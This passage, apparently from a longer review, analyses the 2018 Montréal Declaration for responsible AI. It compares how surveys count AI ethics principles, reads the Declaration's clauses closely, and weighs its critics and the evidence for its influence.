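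The reviews also depend on one another. Ienca and Vayena took documents from the 2019 review's list and reused its categories, so the close match between the table's two columns is not a replication. Still, adding newer documents, including some from China, Russia and Mexico, left the order almost unchanged. Their country list has no entry for Canada, a Council of Europe observer, and the other observers' documents already account for Ienca and Vayena's total for observer states. The Declaration must therefore have been left out or counted among the thirteen documents that they did not assign to a country.

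### Smaller and larger counts

Thilo Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen, preferred a smaller sample he could read more closely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines on 22 issues. He searched Google and several academic databases, used AlgorithmWatch's inventory to check for gaps, and left out documents more than five years old, most company policies and most texts with a purely national focus. He usually marked an issue as covered only if a document discussed it for at least a paragraph, but he counted passing mentions in very short documents.

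Privacy and fairness were the most common, each appearing in 18 of the 22 documents, followed by accountability in 17. Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues are ones for which engineers have technical fixes, such as software that detects bias. If so, the agreement may partly reflect what companies know how to build. But the pattern is far from perfect. Explainability has attracted a great deal of technical work but appeared in only 10 documents, while 16 documents were counted in a row that combines sustainability and well-being with the common good, which software can't deliver.

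Hagendorff used the 2018 Declaration. He cites it under that year, and his count of eight women and ten men among its authors matches the eighteen people credited in the final text. The Declaration covers 11 of his 22 issues, about the average for documents from science. His preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), marks the Declaration as covering solidarity and the common good and sustainability, but not human oversight. This is surprising because the 2018 principle of responsibility is about keeping people answerable for decisions.

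In the preprint, Hagendorff also identifies the Declaration as the only one of 21 guidelines to address democratic control of AI and to forbid using AI to impose a way of life on people. By 2020 he had added a new AI Now report to the sample, which also did both. He could not have made this observation from the Declaration's draft, which did not ask for democratic control of AI. The choice of version matters a great deal for identifying what is unusual about one document, though it barely affects a count of common principles.

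Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to compare in one chart. They sorted the contents into eight themes, each made up of several narrower principles. According to the summary in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. The least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, appeared in 69%. These shares are higher than in the Zurich count, as one would expect with prominent documents and broad themes. Any one document, including the Montreal Declaration, can change a share by at most three percentage points.

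Such counts can group different concerns under one principle. Fjeld and colleagues, for example, count two documents towards privacy: a Chinese white paper on AI standards, which says that AI may obtain more information about people than they agreed to share, and an Indian discussion paper, which calls for the public to understand enough to give real consent.

Corrêa and colleagues assembled 200 documents from 37 countries. They started from AlgorithmWatch's inventory and a second online collection, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Ten researchers divided up the reading, and one person then went through all 200 documents again to make the coding consistent. They identified 17 groups of principles, from transparency to the rights of children. Privacy was the least common of the original five principles in the 2019 review, where 56% of documents mentioned it. Corrêa and colleagues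 collected 137 descriptions of privacy, so up to 69% of their documents mention it, and on these figures it has become more common.

Canada has 11 documents in this sample, as many as China. Each document accounts for half a percentage point, so which version of the Montreal text was used would matter even less than in the 2019 review. Geographic coverage had hardly improved, with South America, Africa and Oceania together supplying less than 4.5% of the documents.

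### How categories make a principle rare or common

Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in 7% of the documents they reviewed, while Hagendorff found it in half of his. Most of the gap probably comes from how they grouped the principles. Hagendorff counted "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" as one category, and inclusion is a common word, whereas Jobin and colleagues put inclusion under justice. Corrêa and colleagues had solidarity on their first list of principles, but they merged similar principles as they worked, and it is not among the final 17.

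The figures for sustainability vary just as much. Corrêa and colleagues report that only 4% of Hagendorff's documents mention it. That figure seems to come from the preprint's row for hidden costs, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling, which is marked for one of the 21 documents. The row that combines sustainability with the common good and well-being is marked for 15.

The finding therefore shows only that few documents use the word "solidarity" or something close to it. Explicit concern with solidarity may be partly European, as Floridi and colleagues suspected. Three of the six documents in the 2019 count came from EU bodies or the Finnish government, though another came from South Korea. Ienca and Vayena also found that documents from Council of Europe members stress solidarity more than those from elsewhere.

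## Close readings of the Declaration and the evidence of its influence

A count of principles can show that the 2018 Declaration includes solidarity, but understanding what it means by solidarity requires reading the clauses. The Montréal Declaration mostly uses the word in a different sense from most documents that Jobin and colleagues filed under solidarity. Those documents are about work and call for a strong safety net for people who lose their jobs to automation. The European Group's version also mentions social insurance.

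### Solidarity as human relationships

Most of the principle's six clauses concern personal ties. AI should make people less isolated and help them work together, and health systems that use it must consider a patient's relationships with family and staff. Another clause says AI should not replace people in duties that need "quality human relationships". This is the closest the principle comes to addressing job losses, but it protects relationships rather than jobs, so it counts against replacing a nurse with a robot but not against replacing a lorry driver with a self-driving lorry. The sixth clause is about making the distribution of risks fairer and more mutual, which could include unemployment insurance, though it doesn't mention work or income.

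The drafters had thought about jobs. The Declaration's preamble warns that AI may disrupt the job market, and in an article published in The Conversation the day after the launch, Bengio wrote that many computer scientists supported a kind of guaranteed wage because they did not want their work to put millions of people on the street. But none of the ten principles calls for income support.

### The well-being of sentient beings

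A being is sentient if it can feel things such as pleasure or pain, so the first principle covers many animals as well as people. Taken literally, the principle is very demanding, since a system that cut a poultry farm's costs by making the birds' lives worse would violate it.

The five clauses underneath are much less ambitious. Only one mentions other sentient beings, and it says that people may pursue their preferences as long as they do not harm those beings. The rest deal with human concerns such as working conditions and digital stress. The Declaration mentions biodiversity under sustainable development, but protecting a species is different from caring how an individual animal fares. So although the Declaration gives animals moral standing, it includes almost no instructions for developers about them.

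### Who has to understand the system

A survey would probably classify much of the principle of democratic participation as transparency, but its clauses set different requirements for different people. When a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, the system's creators must be able to understand how the system reached it. The person affected should be able to get a justification in plain language that gives the most important factors and takes the form we would expect from a human decision-maker. Public authorities must be able to inspect the code, even if a private company owns it. If a public authority uses an algorithm to make decisions, everyone must have access to the code, unless misuse could be seriously dangerous.

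Under the Declaration, a customer refused a loan by a bank's system should learn which facts about their finances counted most, and a regulator should be able to check the code. The bank need not publish its code, but a tax office using a similar system would have to. Creators' duty to understand how their system reaches decisions is the hardest to meet. Developers cannot fully trace why a large neural network produces a particular output, so on a strict reading the Declaration rules out such networks for lending or hiring.

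The principle also requires AI to be subject to democratic control, but the clause on citizens is weaker. It states that they should have "the opportunity and skills to deliberate" on the aims and limits of public systems that significantly affect them, without obliging governments to follow their conclusions.

### The Declaration beside other guidelines

The project's own report, Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino's *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2018), compares the draft with seven other reports, using the draft's seven values as headings. This made it easy to find what the other reports lacked, such as concern for animals, but hard to find gaps in the draft itself.

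In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, Luccioni and Bengio (2019) compared the 2018 Declaration with the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, calling them the two most relevant and extensive sets of guidelines. Bengio was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write the Declaration. The comparison takes about a page and follows no stated method. Luccioni and Bengio find many similar principles, including transparency and people's control over their data. They credit Montreal with practical recommendations, such as auditing and certifying AI systems to prevent discrimination, and the IEEE with proposing human well-being as the main measure of a system's success.

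Luccioni and Bengio are more useful on how principles conflict. Training a model for longer and on more data may make it work equally well for every demographic group, but it also uses more energy. This puts the Declaration's principle of equity in conflict with its principle of sustainable development, and the text does not specify how much extra carbon is acceptable for a fairer model. They suggest four questions for practitioners to ask themselves, including who will benefit or suffer from the technology and how the job fits with their values.

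Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) took a more critical approach in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, reading seven statements closely for assumptions that their writers shared but did not argue for. Besides the Montreal Declaration, the sample included the Toronto Declaration on human rights in machine learning and statements from the Partnership on AI, OpenAI, and the ethics board of Axon, a company that sells police equipment. The researchers stopped collecting statements in May 2018, so they read the draft of the Montreal Declaration and the discussion questions published with it.

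They found that the statements treat AI's arrival as inevitable and its ethics as a job for experts, mainly technical ones. The statements scrutinise design decisions but hardly touch business decisions, and they offer only "better building" as a way forward. In Montreal's draft, for example, a question under justice concerned the concentration of power and wealth in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed was about building AI that reduces discrimination.

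The criticism fits the final text less well. The 2018 Declaration calls for enough variety among AI services to prevent de facto monopolies, and for acceptable working conditions from the extraction of raw materials to data processing. It reserves the decision to kill for human beings, which in effect rules out weapons that choose whom to kill. At least one of the draft's questions also became a rule. The question was whether it was acceptable not to tell people that medical or legal advice came from a chatbot, and under the final text users should easily be able to tell. Even so, most of the clauses concern how to build AI well, and few concern what not to build.

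### Raso's critique

Raso (2024), a legal scholar at McGill University, makes the most detailed criticism of the 2018 text in *Responsible AI*. Raso calls the Declaration a touchstone for responsible AI advocates in Montreal and beyond, but searched for all published articles on it and found only six, none by legal scholars.

One of Raso's objections is that the Declaration separates artificial from human intelligence too neatly. When a government agency refuses someone a benefit, officials, software, old databases and the agency's own procedures all contribute to the result. A duty to disclose the algorithm's main factors may therefore not reveal the real cause, such as a badly kept database or a poorly trained caseworker. Raso would rather assign specific duties to each part of the system, such as audits throughout its life and documentation for its datasets. The argument exposes a weakness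 in principles addressed to everyone at once.

Raso also argues that the Declaration treats harm as something that may happen later, although algorithms already harm people. San Francisco and Oakland have banned police use of facial recognition, whereas the Declaration doesn't name any technology that governments should ban. Raso cites a similar complaint from the social scientists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin, who say the text avoids the question of whether AI technologies are safe or should be developed at all. Their complaint goes too far, because the Declaration requires strict safety tests before a system reaches the market and forbids using oppressive surveillance to impose a way of life on people. But the workshops relied on scenarios set in 2025, and Raso is probably right that starting from present cases would have produced sharper rules.

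Raso's objection to "sentient beings" is the least convincing. Raso worries that the phrase could divide human populations, links it to movements such as longtermism and transhumanism, and suggests that the text leaves hierarchies of race and gender acceptable. Yet the first clause under equity forbids AI that creates or reinforces discrimination based on sexual or ethnic differences, among others. Greene and colleagues mention that the draft also asked whether an autonomous system should be able to run an abattoir, so the drafters were evidently thinking of animals. Raso has a better point about another clause in the principle that mentions sentient beings. It allows AI to cause "ill-being" if this achieves a greater well-being, but does not say whose. The clause might therefore permit a system that made warehouse workers miserable and customers slightly happier.

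### Participation and legitimacy

Raso calls the consultation opaque and asks who took part, what information they received and how far they could dissent. The drafting team also had no experts in race studies, disability studies, media studies or science and technology studies, fields that have long criticised technology.

The Declaration's defenders see its consultation as its main strength. Bengio wrote in The Conversation that it rested on "vast consensus" and included "all forms of expertise". Dilhac defended it more carefully in testimony to MPs, published on openparliament.ca. Dilhac argued that everyone should have a say in AI because it affects everyone, and that experts in a diverse society cannot settle its dilemmas alone because these involve many values. Dilhac also said that people will not trust AI unless they are part of the conversation, although including them does not guarantee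 trust. The same testimony told companies to stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts.

Much of this reply is convincing. The project published summaries of what the workshop tables discussed, so the process was less opaque than Raso suggests, and participants' complaints led to new principles. But Bengio's claim about expertise is exaggerated, given the fields Raso lists. And although companies did not write the Declaration, one of its authors ran Facebook's AI lab in Montreal.

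The home page of the project's website, which carries *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023), goes further and claims "strong democratic legitimacy" for the project's recommendations. This claim is harder to defend, because no electorate chose the participants and the authors kept the final say over the text. The consultation makes the Declaration better informed than a list written by a company's ethics team, but doesn't give it the authority of a law.

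### Who signed, and what they thought they were signing

The project's list of signatories, *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, has 306 organisations. Of the 25 shown on the page, 13 are Canadian and 6 are French. They include Quebec's professional orders for physiotherapists and human resources advisers, a translation and language business, and an Indonesian group that defends free expression online. Signing creates no enforceable obligations, so the number of signatories mainly measures goodwill.

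Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student from Grenoble, contacted nearly 150 signatories and interviewed about ten to find out what signing had changed (*Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, 2023). Dilhac was one of the supervisors. Many organisations had signed despite having little to do with computing, because they read the text as a general charter of ethics. Some signatories came to it after experiences such as harassment, bereavement or identity theft.

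Respondents also interpreted the principles in their own ways, often using "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics. Some took "democracy" to mean spreading AI tools more widely, while the Declaration's principle is largely about public scrutiny of them. "Solidarity" came to include access to data, perhaps free for researchers and paid for by companies. One respondent thought that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms. The Declaration, however, says it is not reasonable to blame developers when their reliable system causes harm while someone is using it as intended.

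Bretel's respondents were probably more engaged than the average signatory, since most of those contacted did not give an interview. If even they read the principles so differently, a signature is weak evidence that an organisation follows the text. Respondents described practices that fit the Declaration, such as auditable models and elected boards, but Bretel does not establish that the Declaration caused them.

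### Tools built on the ten principles

Borrowing from the Declaration is easiest to prove when a document acknowledges it. In *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) turned the Declaration's ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design or manage AI systems. They wrote it for Obvia, a Quebec-based research network on the effects of AI, after an organisation commissioned a tool related to the Declaration. For each question, a team chooses an answer from "a lot" to "no" and suggests improvements.

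The questionnaire makes the principles easier to use but narrows some of them. The section on well-being quotes the phrase "all sentient beings", but its questions cover only "clients or users". This leaves out animals and people affected by a system they don't use, such as someone flagged by a police algorithm. The solidarity section, however, includes a question about whether a system could replace employees who deal with other people, which addresses jobs more explicitly than the original does.

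The project's page *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* lists this guide and nine other items. One of them, a 2022 guide to responsible AI in healthcare from the Université de Montréal's hospital centre, also clearly borrows from the Declaration, as it is based on the ten principles. Quebec's financial regulator published a report on AI in finance in 2021 after two years of work with Dilhac's team, but the team's involvement alone does not show how much of the report came from the Declaration. Other items are less closely connected to the Declaration. For example, the page lists a white paper on AI in cities as a joint product of Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for cities, and its description does not mention the Declaration.

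The clear cases of the Declaration being used are mostly local and come from institutions close to the original project. Marchildon and colleagues thank two of the Declaration's authors for their help, and the hospital belongs to the same university.

The project also published an activity report for 2018–2022. According to its notice, Montréal Declaration (2022), the report covers initiatives based on the principles or "inspired by" them, and draws on a consultation with the Declaration's authors, partners and signatories. The report is a useful record of activity, but people with a stake in the Declaration supplied the evidence, and nearly any project on responsible AI could count as inspired by it.

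### Parliament and UNESCO

Dilhac's appearance before the House of Commons ethics committee shows that MPs wanted to hear about the Declaration, but not that they acted on it. In the testimony on openparliament.ca, Dilhac told them that the team hoped to consult people across Canada on turning the principles into human rights for a digital society. There is somewhat better evidence of influence on the Quebec government. Raso reports that the office of the province's chief scientist promoted the Declaration and even relied on it, though the office was not independent of the project, because the chief scientist heads the research funds that supported it.

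The most important claim of international influence concerns UNESCO, which adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. According to the project's own account, *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*, Mila and Dilhac's Algora Lab ran about 50 discussions for UNESCO in summer 2020, with 611 participants from 54 countries. They used the Montreal consultation method, but the participants discussed a text written by a committee of experts. If the account is accurate, UNESCO's process borrowed Montreal's method, but that does not mean the Recommendation borrowed the Declaration's principles.

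UNESCO's text says that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, much as the Declaration says that only human beings may decide to kill. But campaigners against autonomous weapons had been demanding this for years before either text appeared, so both could have taken the idea from them. Showing that UNESCO took a principle from Montreal would require more specific evidence, such as distinctive wording or a record of the drafting.

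### Use in 2025 and 2026

The Declaration remains open for signature and is available in ten languages, but the project around it has become less active. In 2023, the Declaration was still being translated, with a Japanese version added that year. About forty people from 20 countries also attended a summer school on AI and human rights run by the university and Mila, and the project gave $13,276 to research on AI and disability. The notice of that grant, *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities*, is dated 14 December 2023 and was still the newest item on the project's English home page in June 2026.

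Tools based on the Declaration have outlasted the news coverage of it. In October 2025 Obvia issued an English translation of Marchildon and colleagues' questionnaire, four years after the original. Obvia evidently expected that English-speaking teams would still want to test their systems against the ten principles, but the translation does not show how many have done so.
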